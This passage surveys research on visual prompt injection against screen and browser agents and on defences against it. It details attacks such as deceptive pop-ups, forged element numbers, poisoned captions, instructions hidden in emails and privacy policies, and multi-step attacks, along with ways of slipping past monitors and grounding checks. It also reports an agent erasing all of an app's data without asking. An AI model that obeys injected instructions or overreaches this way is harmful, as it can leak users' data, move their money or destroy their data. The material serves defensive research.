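In some attacks, the agent's reasoning showed no sign of the attack. One screenshot agent, asked about flights from New York, wrote that it would click on the departure field but then gave the coordinates stated in the pop-up. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have approved the click.

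### Newer agents and ordinary-looking pop-ups

Two years later, inaccurate clicking no longer gave screenshot agents much protection. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups that resemble ordinary sign-in, verification and permission notices. The pop-ups gave no position to click, and their basic versions used the same wording on all ten websites, whatever the user had asked for.

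Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. One received a plain screenshot and answered with coordinates, while the other also received a numbered list of page elements and answered with a number. An attack counted as a success only if the agent downloaded the attacker's file, typed something into a false sign-in page or granted a permission. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0 per cent of runs for the screenshot agent and 89.3 per cent for the agent with the list.

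The new study used a different model and different pop-ups from the 2024 study, so the two don't measure the same gap. But the new result fits the prediction that more accurate coordinates would make screenshot agents as easy to attack as agents that choose numbered labels.

The rates may be higher than they would be on a live site. The page behind each pop-up was only a picture of a website, and the pop-up had a single button, which left the agent little else to click. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses a fairer design. Its pop-ups have one button to accept and another to reject. Either button closes the pop-up, and only accepting counts as a successful attack.

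*Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) tested seven phone agents and found that misleading third-party content affected all of them, at an average rate of 28.8 per cent in human-written scenarios. How easily an agent was misled depended closely on how it perceived the screen and on its underlying model.

### Forged element numbers

A pop-up attracts clicks to itself. An attacker can also make the agent press a genuine button by lying about that button's number.

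Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, demonstrated an attack on browser agents that read a page as a text list with a number for each element. The attacker only needs to be able to post text on the page, such as a product review. The text imitates an entry in the list and gives an invented button the number of a real one.

On the payment page, for example, a supplier's comment might describe a "Next page" button and give it the number that belongs to "Pay all". If the model answers with that number to turn the page, the application clicks "Pay all" and pays every supplier. The agent becomes a confused deputy even though it clicks the numbered button accurately.

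The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission first, but did not identify the element it was about to click. In tests on six models, forged entries in web-page data succeeded in 33.3 to 100 per cent of cases. Anthropic and Google have acknowledged the reports.

Like the misleading icons described earlier, the forged entry contains no instruction for a filter to detect. A monitor that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's task may also miss the attack.

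ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gave elements random identifiers, which the attacker could not predict. The other agents numbered elements in order. The application's own table also stays correct during the attack, so a program could compare the name in the table, "Pay all", with the "Next page" button the model meant to press.

These were identifiers in text, and there does not seem to be a comparable test with forged numbers drawn on an image. Random identifiers would not stop ordinary pop-ups, because an attacker doesn't need to predict a pop-up's number if the labelling software shows that number to the model.

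### Captions as a way in

The text that accompanies a screenshot can mislead an agent even when the attacker controls only a picture. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who is an ordinary user of a VisualWebArena site, such as a seller, and can change one product photo or add text to a listing. The researchers wrote 200 tasks with a specific aim for the attacker, such as making the agent choose a particular product. They started each task on the page with the altered item and counted success per task.

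Many VisualWebArena agents use a separate model to caption images. An attacker altered a photo that covered less than 5 per cent of the page so that an open captioning model would describe it falsely. The changes were too small for a person to notice. The attacker achieved their aim in 67 per cent of tasks against agents using GPT-4V and 31 per cent against agents using GPT-4o.

For GPT-4o, 92 per cent of the captions contained the attacker's message, and the agent acted on roughly one in three of those. The attack's success rate fell to 19 per cent when GPT-4o, whose weights the attacker could not inspect, wrote its own captions, and to 10 per cent with no captions. The captions that helped the agent understand the page were therefore also the easiest route for the attack.

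Adding a model to check the agent's work reduced attack success with GPT-4o from 31 to 25 per cent when the attacker could not influence the checker. When the checker also read the false caption, attack success instead rose to 36 per cent, because the checker approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes recommended them when it prompted the agent to try again.

Comparing each caption with a fresh description of the picture stopped nearly all attacks on the captioning model. But 70 per cent of the pages had more than ten pictures, so the check requires many extra model calls, and an attacker could also target the model that writes the new descriptions. A second source of information about the page adds little protection if the attacker can alter both sources. These figures are for 2024 models.

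### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to ignore pop-ups. Zhang, Yu and Yang added such a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, but the attack success rate barely changed. A more specific warning also told the agent to ignore instructions to click. On OSWorld, it lowered the rate to 52.0 per cent for the screenshot agent and 72.3 per cent for the labelled one, but on VisualWebArena the rate fell only from 62.1 to 60.2 per cent. The more specific warning might also make an agent disregard legitimate instructions on a page.

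Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but the screenshot agent still clicked on a pop-up at least once in 32 per cent of tasks. After a small change to the pop-up's wording, that rose to 44 per cent of tasks, although the agent clicked on one in only 10.4 per cent of steps.

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025) gives the agent worked examples instead of a warning. In each example, the agent looks for risky or distracting elements before planning its action.

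Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retested both approaches against their own pop-ups. They used a fixed version of each attack and an adaptive one, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the pop-up across as many as ten attempts.

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed attack (% of runs) | Screenshot agent, adaptive (% of runs) | Agent with element list, fixed attack (% of runs) | Agent with element list, adaptive (% of runs) |
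|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | not tested | 89.3 | not tested |
| Warning from the 2024 study | 98.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| Worked examples | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

The warning did not help either agent. Worked examples protected the screenshot agent fairly well until the attacker adapted, but did not protect the agent with the element list. Pop-ups prepared against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on two other 2026 models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, with average success rates of 84 to 95 per cent across the defences tested.

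### Changing the model's middle layers

*LaSM* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2025) alters the model instead of the prompt. It builds on the observation that a model's attention to a pop-up's buttons differs between right and wrong answers. A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which combines information from different places in the input, and a second part, which processes the result. LaSM multiplies the weights of both parts by about 1.1 in selected layers and needs no further training.

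The method chooses which layers to scale by first scaling all of them, then narrowing the range from each end as long as this makes the model close more pop-ups. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, it selected layers 7 to 18.

Why the defence works is not fully understood. Attention differed most between right and wrong answers in layers 21 to 26, but scaling those layers made the defence worse. The results also depend heavily on the amount of scaling. In one test, the model closed 95 per cent of pop-ups at a factor of 1.10, but 29 per cent at 1.05 and 16 per cent at 1.30.

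The main test used 2,400 phone screenshots with pop-ups, and the model succeeded only if it chose to close the pop-up. Some pop-ups had text unrelated to the user's request and others had text that matched it. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Prompt | Unrelated text, without LaSM (% closed) | Unrelated text, with LaSM (% closed) | Matching text, without LaSM (% closed) | Matching text, with LaSM (% closed) |
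|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 18.9 | 66.4 | 14.8 | 68.3 |
| Warning from the 2024 study | 39.5 | 64.8 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| "Reasoning" prompt | 96.3 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 99.8 |

The "reasoning" prompt did better than LaSM alone, but the test favoured it. The prompt included an instruction to close the page if nothing on it was useful, and every screenshot contained a pop-up to close. The supplement to *LaSM* reports that this prompt became much less reliable when the pop-up appeared beside working interface elements.

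LaSM also looks less effective in a test on whole tasks. The researchers took 224 phone tasks that OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could complete without error and added one pop-up to each. The completion rate was 18.75 per cent with no defence, 24.55 with a warning and 30.36 with LaSM. With LaSM, the model closed 41.9 per cent of the pop-ups, so in about a ninth of the tasks it closed the pop-up and then failed at something else.

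LaSM requires access to the model's weights, so users of most commercial models cannot apply it. It was also less effective on two newer open agents based on Qwen3-VL, which closed only 30 and 35 per cent of pop-ups with LaSM applied.

### Pop-ups the agent needs

Agents can't safely ignore every pop-up, because some are prompts to log in or save the user's work. An agent may have to close even a hostile pop-up before continuing the task.

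*FocusAgent* (2025) describes a defence that uses a language model to filter the page's text before the agent reads it. On a set of web tasks, this cut the success rate of pop-up attacks from over 80 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the agent completed only about 2 per cent of the tasks. The filter had removed the pop-up from the text, including its close button, so the pop-up stayed open and blocked the page. Putting the button back would have exposed the agent to the attack again, because the button contained the attacker's text.

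Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a detector on their attack pages. The detector stopped every attack in their test, but it also flagged harmless versions of the same pop-ups in 38.9 per cent of cases for the screenshot agent and 76.7 per cent for the agent with the element list. Before this training, it stopped almost none of the attacks and raised false alarms in 1.1 per cent of cases.

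## Malicious instructions in on-screen content

Accurate grounding does not protect an agent against prompt injection, because the instructions on the page change the agent's goal, and the agent then accurately clicks the element that fits the new goal. In tests since 2025, these attacks have succeeded between 0 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, where the instruction appeared and how the researchers defined success.

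### Why accurate clicks do not help

Suppose the supplier's March invoice includes a note claiming that payments have moved to a new page, with a link to it. A deceived agent plans to "click the link to the new payment page" and clicks it accurately. Oracle grounding, in which a person locates the target, would not change the outcome because the person would point to the same link.

Checks for misplaced clicks do not help either. Even comparing the clicked element's name with the agent's description would show a match.

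Better grounding can even help the attacker. Suppose the agent adopts the attacker's aim with probability *a*, the attack needs *k* clicks, and each click independently lands correctly with probability *g*. If the agent cannot recover from a miss, then

P(attack succeeds) = *a* × *g*ᵏ

If *a* is 25 per cent and the attack takes three clicks, it succeeds 12.8 per cent of the time when the agent hits 80 per cent of its targets, and 24.3 per cent of the time when it hits 99 per cent. The agent is equally likely to follow the malicious instruction in both cases, but the more accurate agent is more likely to complete all three clicks. Of the changes considered here, only lowering *a* helps the user.

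### Pop-ups, messages and emails

In *VPI-BENCH*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often agents began a malicious task and how often they completed it. They built 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attacker controls only a pop-up advertisement, a chat message or an email, and knows neither the user's request nor how the agent works. A person could easily see the instructions, but the researchers assume that nobody is watching.

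In about 55 per cent of the cases, the attacker wants both an unauthorised action, such as changing a file, and a leak of private data. In the rest, the attacker wants only one of these. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts matched those of human judges on 98 per cent of attempts and 95 per cent of completions.

The researchers tested Claude controlling a whole computer and six models running in Browser Use, an open-source framework for browser agents. The table shows the share of cases in which selected agents completed the malicious task.

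| Agent | Amazon (%) | Booking (%) | BBC (%) | Messenger (%) | Email (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

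Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's defences for the lower rates when Claude controlled a whole computer rather than just a browser, but the evidence is mixed. The two kinds of agent faced different cases, since many of the attacks need access to local files. On Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the whole computer than in the browser.

The BBC results show that a more capable model can help an attacker. GPT-4o began the malicious task in 94.7 per cent of cases but completed it in only 49.1 per cent. GPT-5 began it every time and completed it in 96.5 per cent. The attacks also misled UI-TARS, but it lacked the ability to complete the malicious tasks.

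Malicious instructions worked better when they resembled the user's request. When the user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to emails, the model began the malicious task in 96.67 per cent of cases, compared with 16.67 per cent when the user asked for a summary. An agent already making a payment may therefore be especially likely to follow a malicious instruction to make a different one.

Agents followed the malicious instruction both when it was in the first email of an inbox and when it was in the last. Adding a warning to the system prompt made agents follow the instruction less often for some combinations of model and platform and more often for others. All the models in this study are now at least a year old.

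### Instructions in the fine print

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, hid commands in a privacy policy that opened before the user could complete a form. Such an attacker runs the website or has broken into it, and so has more control than someone who sends an email. The study used 39 tasks on pages modelled on 19 real websites, including those of airlines, health services and government offices. Each agent's prompt contained a fictional person's details and an instruction to protect the user's privacy.

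An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the command in the policy, for example by opening a phishing page and entering sensitive data there. The rates per task were:

| Agent or model | Attack succeeded (%) | User's task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 17.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 | 74.4 |
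| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4 | 87.2 |

Operator was the hardest to mislead but also completed the fewest tasks. It may have resisted some attacks simply by giving up early.

Thirty-nine people did the same tasks, and 38 of them accepted the malicious policy. In 89.7 per cent of cases, the participant also entered the sensitive data requested in the policy. This rate is not strictly comparable with the agents' rates, because the researchers defined success differently for people. The participants also used fictional details and might have taken more care with their own.

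Chen and colleagues think that people fail because they skip the fine print, while agents fail because they read it and give it as much weight as everything else on the page. Either way, the result is discouraging for human oversight, because someone who accepts a policy without reading it is unlikely to stop an agent that has read it and followed its instructions.

The same study tested pages that influenced the user's choice without giving a command. When a form had a paid membership switched on by default, the agents left it on in 74 to 100 per cent of cases. Emotional appeals to buy the membership worked on agents at most 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for people. The paper gives the human rate for the default setting as 76.9 per cent in a table but 35.9 per cent in the text, so it is unclear how people compare with agents on that test.

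### Comments and product listings on phones

Android makes it hard for an outsider to put a pop-up over someone else's app, but anyone can post a comment or write a product description. *Hijacking JARVIS* tested this kind of content in 58 tasks across eight apps. The misleading rate, the share of runs in which the agent took the action the attacker wanted, averaged 9.8 per cent for a bare instruction, 24.8 per cent when the instruction also mentioned something relevant to the task, and 28.8 per cent for text that people had written to suit the task and the app.

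Text in this last group was most effective when it told the agent to stop work, with an average misleading rate of 43.1 per cent, compared with 34.9 per cent for clicks and 8.5 per cent for navigation commands, such as returning to the home screen. Grounding plays no part in stopping, because the agent does not have to find an element. An agent that used UGround to locate elements and GPT-4o to plan had the highest success rate without an attack, 48.3 per cent, but that rate fell by 36.2 percentage points when the text told it to stop.

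False content can also cause damage that the attacker did not ask for. One agent was asked to delete one recipe, but a false message led it to treat the app as broken. It opened the phone's settings and erased all the app's data, including every recipe, without asking the user.

A separate test on single screenshots examined how the agent's view of the screen affected these attacks. The agent received a text description of the on-screen elements, a screenshot or both, and the false content appeared in whatever it received.

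| Model | Misled with text (%) | Misled with screenshot (%) | Misled with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3 | 21.8 | 23.2 |

When there was no attack, the agents were more accurate if they had the screen image as well as text. Claude chose the right action and element 82.3 per cent of the time with both, compared with 72.7 per cent with text alone. But all three models were easiest to mislead when they had both. The researchers suggest that models accept visual input too readily and that matching text reinforces it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that a second source adds little protection if the attacker can alter both.

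In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of malicious on-screen content. They turned 96 screenshots from ten popular apps into 1,111 altered versions, each with attacker-written text in a place where users normally write, such as a review or a profile. An attack succeeded if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted. Success rates for the five models tested ranged from 23.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

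An attack's success depended far more on the attacker's aim than on the choice of model. Text that resembled routine guidance, such as a request to wait, succeeded up to 88 per cent of the time, while attempts to make the agent press "back" or type something rarely worked. Success also varied by app, averaging 43 per cent on Amazon and 20 per cent on TikTok.

The study did not measure how often the agents made the same mistakes on unaltered screenshots. The researchers also chose user requests for which the attacker's text would be a plausible place to act. Some of the attacks' apparent successes may therefore be ordinary agent errors.

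Both phone studies suggest that checking for suspicious-looking content is a poor defence against malicious text in ordinary parts of the screen. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, a detector based on GPT-4o mini flagged 98.3 per cent of pop-up attacks but only 37.9 per cent of attacks placed in normal parts of an app. It also flagged 10.3 per cent of clean screens. Guo and colleagues tried a similar detector, which caught 58.7 per cent of their altered screenshots and wrongly flagged 36.5 per cent of the originals. How realistic an attack looked had no measurable relation to whether it worked.

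The average rates in the two studies are similar, but one study counts whole task runs and the other counts single actions. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues scored both sets of attacks the same way on three apps that the studies share. The older attacks succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often, although human raters found them less realistic.

### Attacks spread over several steps

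An attacker can also split an attack across several pieces of content, so that none contains an obviously harmful request. Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker of this kind in *Conartist*. The attacker first practises on its own copy of an agent and revises its approach after each failure. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if records from the test environment showed that the harm had occurred.

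Most of the cases involved agents that use software tools instead of a screen. In 576 of these cases, a single direct instruction never worked on Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 5.5. Conartist succeeded in 17.2 to 32.1 per cent of cases within three attempts. A model that resists every simple injection can therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who plans ahead.

The screen-based test was much smaller, with 24 cases on an imitation of Reddit. Conartist succeeded against Qwen3.5-Plus in 54.2 per cent of cases on the first attempt and 66.7 per cent within three attempts. The best earlier method reached 37.5 per cent within three.

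Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much better. Attacks on it succeeded in four of 24 cases (16.7 per cent), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 36 per cent. Rong and colleagues report that Anthropic's service checked new screenshots for injections and refused to continue if it found one. These refusals also kept the agent from finishing users' tasks. It completed only 41.7 per cent of them, and none when the attack was obvious. On the payment page, such a refusal would keep the money safe, but the attacker could still prevent the invoice from being paid.

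### The rates developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how its own agents handle malicious instructions. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Google did not publish separate rates for each use of an agent, such as coding or operating a screen.

| Model and test | Without safeguards (%) | With safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, share of attacks | 8.0 | 1.4 |
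| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, one attempt | 17.8 | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, within 200 attempts | 78.6 | 57.1 |

The safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model. Anthropic's browser test used an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The older safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. For Sonnet 4.5, they lowered it from 13.8 to 10.8 per cent, and the improved safeguards lowered it to 1.9 per cent.

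The 1.4 per cent is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so it does not show how many environments the attacker eventually broke into. If every attack had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much harder to exploit than others.

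Attacks on Opus 4.6 when it was operating a screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200, but about a fifth of the tests withstood every attempt. The model was easier to protect in a restricted coding environment, where it resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

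Anthropic reports much better results for Claude Opus 5, a later 2026 model. According to its system card, which describes the model's safety tests, the largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection, including when the model operates a computer or browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the card's browser result as zero successful attacks across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

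Some outside evidence supports the improvement, but none supports the figure of zero. In a general injection test by Gray Swan, a security firm, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of strong attacks on Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7 per cent with one attempt to 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rival models had rates as high as 92 per cent.

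Neither Gray Swan test is specific to screens. Rong and colleagues independently ran a screen-based test of a recent Claude model, but they tested Sonnet 5.5, not Opus 5, which scored zero. Attacks succeeded in four of their 24 cases, which is a reason not to assume that the Opus 5 result holds for other Claude models or for attacks spread over several steps.

### Demonstrations on real products

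At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on browsers with built-in agents. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the attacks on ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. "Zero-click" means the user does not have to click anything hostile. The agent reads an email or a social media post while working and follows the attacker's instructions in it.

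In one demonstration, Atlas put items in an Amazon basket, changed the delivery address to the attacker's and had the order placed. In another, the attack on Claude in Chrome took over accounts on several websites through the user's logged-in sessions. CTech reports that attacks on Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Edge could reach developer tools and internal services on the victim's side, and potentially give the attacker control of the machine. Zenity, which sells security for agents and so has a commercial interest in such findings, says it succeeded against every major browser of this kind it tested.

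Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report. SecurityWeek wrote in August that the attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome remained unpatched. It saw no easy fix for Atlas, because the attack relies on the product's intended ability to read web content and act on sites where the user is logged in. According to CTech, some of the companies that Zenity contacted issued fixes, while others argued that the behaviour was intended.

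These were demonstrations by researchers. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation and that approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack. Zenity also reported an active campaign to steal login details, but the attackers hid their attack in skills, packages of instructions that people add to their agents. The campaign shows that criminals are targeting agents, but it is not evidence that they are using on-screen content to do so.

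### Whether the model can solve the problem

In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company plans to use automated testing to find new attacks before criminals do, and to respond quickly with further training and other fixes. Anthropic reported large improvements when it released Opus 4.5, but also described the problem as far from solved.

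According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model.

The model receives the user's request and the page's content together and has to judge which instructions to follow. It cannot ignore everything on the page, because a payment form also contains instructions, such as to enter an amount and press a button. The results from *MIRAGE* show that an attacker can imitate such instructions. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, told CTech that "this is not a bug we can patch away".

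The strongest counterevidence is the recent fall in attack success rates. Direct instructions that fooled most browser agents in 2025 failed in all 576 of Conartist's tool-based cases, and Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's browser test. The tests differ, but they suggest that training and safeguards can make simple attacks rarely succeed. It is less certain that they can do the same for attacks that adapt, since Conartist still succeeded against every model it targeted.

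Much of the disagreement depends on what "solved" means. A model that obeys one malicious instruction in 10,000 would be safe enough for most individual users on most days. But if agents read the same hostile advertisement a million times, about 100 attacks would succeed. A permission rule that forbids payments to new recipients would block those payments every time, however convincing the advertisement was.

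## Defences outside the grounding step

Payment rules are one of several defences that work outside the model. Others limit what the agent reads, which sites it can reach or how much damage one mistake can do. Unlike training or LaSM, these limits can still work after a page has misled the model. But each one blocks something a user might want the agent to do, and several do not protect against a click on the wrong button.

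### Judging an element by its place on the page

A shop's page mixes the shop's own buttons with customers' reviews and other companies' advertisements, and an agent usually reads them all together. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) presents a filter from UC Berkeley that works out who wrote each part of a page, then removes or disables whatever the task does not need. The filter runs between the browser and the agent and requires no changes from the site's developers.

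The filter relies on language models, so an attacker could also try to mislead those models with a hostile review. Villa and Tan therefore give them very little of the page at a time. Because the DOM is a tree, a single chain of containers, which Villa and Tan call the critical path, leads from the root of the page to any given button. For "Pay invoice", this path might run through the main column and the payment form. A supplier's comment further down the page is on a different branch, so it is not part of the path.

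The filter works in four steps:

1. For each button, link or field, a model receives the user's task and the element's critical path, and decides whether the task needs that element.
2. A model labels the path from the top down by author: the site's developer, its users, sellers it hosts, or outside parties such as advertisers. It receives an element and its ancestors but never its siblings or children, and each label is final before the next level appears.
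3. Another model receives only the task and decides which kinds of author the task requires.
4. Ordinary code removes everything by other authors, makes the remaining untrusted content read-only, and rejects any action on a blocked element.

In the second step, a heading such as "Reviews" or a container named "review-card" marks everything below it as user content. Trust can fall on the way down but never rise, a rule that Villa and Tan adapted from the Biba integrity model of 1977. An element *e* gets the lower of the two permissions from the first two steps:

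permission(*e*) = min(*p*_task(*e*), *p*_author(*e*))

An attacker must mislead both steps to unlock a button. This requires hostile text on the path to the button, with no earlier heading or container name showing that the text is untrusted.

Villa and Tan used language models to look for this arrangement on 5,664 saved pages. Of 90,408 paths with untrusted content, 1,086 led to something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier cue. They report this as 0.10 per cent of all untrusted paths, or 0.017 per cent excluding ordinary links. But an attacker chooses where to write and would prefer the 1,086 useful paths, of which 8.7 per cent had no earlier cue.

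### How Prismata performed

The main test used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini and read the accessibility tree. The researchers added three kinds of pop-up and counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the hostile content.

| Pop-up | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, Prismata (%) | Tasks completed, no defence (%) | Tasks completed, Prismata (%) |
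|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| Claims the task is finished | 92.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 24.8 |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 |

The average attack success rate fell from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. Without an attack, the agent's task completion rate fell by 3.3 percentage points, or about one in nine of the tasks it had been able to complete.

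The test suited the defence, because pop-up advertisements are third-party content that few tasks need. Prismata removed or disabled the attack 93.1 per cent of the time on average, so some attacks failed only because the agent ignored them. The success rate of adaptive attacks on 20 tasks fell from between 65 and 100 per cent to zero, but zero successes in 20 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

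Prismata also needs many extra model calls. For a set of 20 tasks, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels. The combined duration of all model requests rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds. Many of the requests run in parallel, so the user's wait would probably grow by less.

The main gap in these defences is hostile content in material the agent must read to do its task. An agent that reads reviews to choose a product can still believe a false one. A note on the March invoice that gives a new bank account could also get past the defences, because the agent cannot pay the invoice without reading it.

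Prismata might also stop some grounding errors, though Villa and Tan did not test this. If the first step determines that paying one invoice does not require "Pay all", the code will reject even an accidental click on that button.

The method does not work for agents that receive only pixels. A screenshot has no containers or class names for software to follow down from the root. A model could try to separate the shop's text from a reviewer's by appearance, but it would have to read the hostile text to do so. Villa and Tan suggest applying the labels to the matching areas of the screenshot, but that would still require a DOM, which many desktop programs lack. Prismata also blocks actions by element identifier, and a click at (620, 420) has no identifier to check.

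### Hiding private content

Masking alters the screenshot, so it can work with any program. It protects private data from the company that runs a cloud model and leaves a hijacked agent with less to leak. In *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested masking on 241 recorded tasks from Android phones and PCs. People had marked the private regions in all 4,080 screenshots.

In the arrangement they propose, software on the user's device finds private items and covers them or replaces the text. A remote model then plans from the altered screenshot. Finding the items is currently the weakest part. The averages for eight models were:

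| What the model had to get right | Android (%) | PC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the screenshot contains anything private | 89.0 | 63.3 |
| The text and position of each private item | 52.9 | 13.5 |
| The same, plus its risk, category and relevance to the task | 8.8 | 0.6 |

On a PC, the models missed about six in seven private items. The test required a close match in position, so some of the missed items might still have been partly covered. Even so, a defence that depends on such a detector would let a lot of private data through.

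The researchers tested planning separately. Each model made one plan from the original screenshot and another from the altered one, and GPT-5 scored how closely the two plans agreed, from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.83, GUI-Owl-7B 1.78 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 0.55. These scores measure how much masking changed the plans, but not whether the plans would have worked.

Masking reduced grounding accuracy considerably. On 970 Android screenshots where the next action was a click, the results were:

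| Model | Original (%) | Black boxes (%) | Replaced text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.92 | 77.51 | 78.55 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.22 | 74.31 | 72.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.54 | 70.59 | 72.66 |

Misses rose from about 3 per cent of clicks to between 21 and 29 per cent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues emphasise that accuracy did not collapse, but the defence is not worth that many extra misses in an agent that makes payments. If the mask covers the suppliers' names, for instance, the model may be unable to identify the row with the right invoice.

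A small locator on the user's device could avoid much of this loss by working from the original screenshot, while the remote planner receives only the masked one. The researchers recommend this kind of split. The split does not stop prompt injection, because a hostile comment that contains no private data stays visible to the planner.

### Writing the plan before looking at the screen

An injected instruction cannot change a plan that the agent finished before it read the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a screen, building on CaMeL, an earlier design for agents that call software tools.

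The system uses two models. The planner receives the user's request but never the screen, and writes a complete program in advance. A second model examines the screen and can only answer the program's queries, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open. For the March invoice, the program might close any cookie notice, check that the right invoice is open, get the position of "Pay invoice" and click there. Hostile text on the page can make the second model give a wrong answer, but it cannot add a step that sends money somewhere else.

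Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to plan for many screens that may never appear. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that did not run. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

The headline figures understate the loss of usefulness. Foerster and colleagues report that large models keep up to 57 per cent of their performance on OSWorld. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the separation. With it, Claude solved 62 of them (56.9 per cent) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4 per cent) on a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to tasks such as banking, where a user cannot run five attempts on a real account and keep the best one.

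For smaller models, the paper claims an improvement of up to 19 per cent. That figure appears to compare three attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B with the separation against one attempt without it. On a single attempt, the separated system solved 51 of 339 automatically scored tasks, while the ordinary agent's published success rate is equivalent to 60.

The remaining attacks exploit the grounding step. Foerster and colleagues call them branch steering, because the attacker manipulates the second model's output so that the program takes a harmful branch, one that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. When the program requests the notice's position, the second model returns the advertisement's position, and the program clicks the advertisement, which opens the attacker's site.

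The researchers tried checking the answer against the DOM and asking other models to confirm it. The DOM check caught simple advertisements but missed more elaborate ones whose code also imitated a cookie notice. An attack that altered the advertisement's pixels got past even a strict version of the check by other models, which already produced many false alarms. Separation therefore makes accurate grounding more important for security, because a lookalike button is one of the few attacks still possible.

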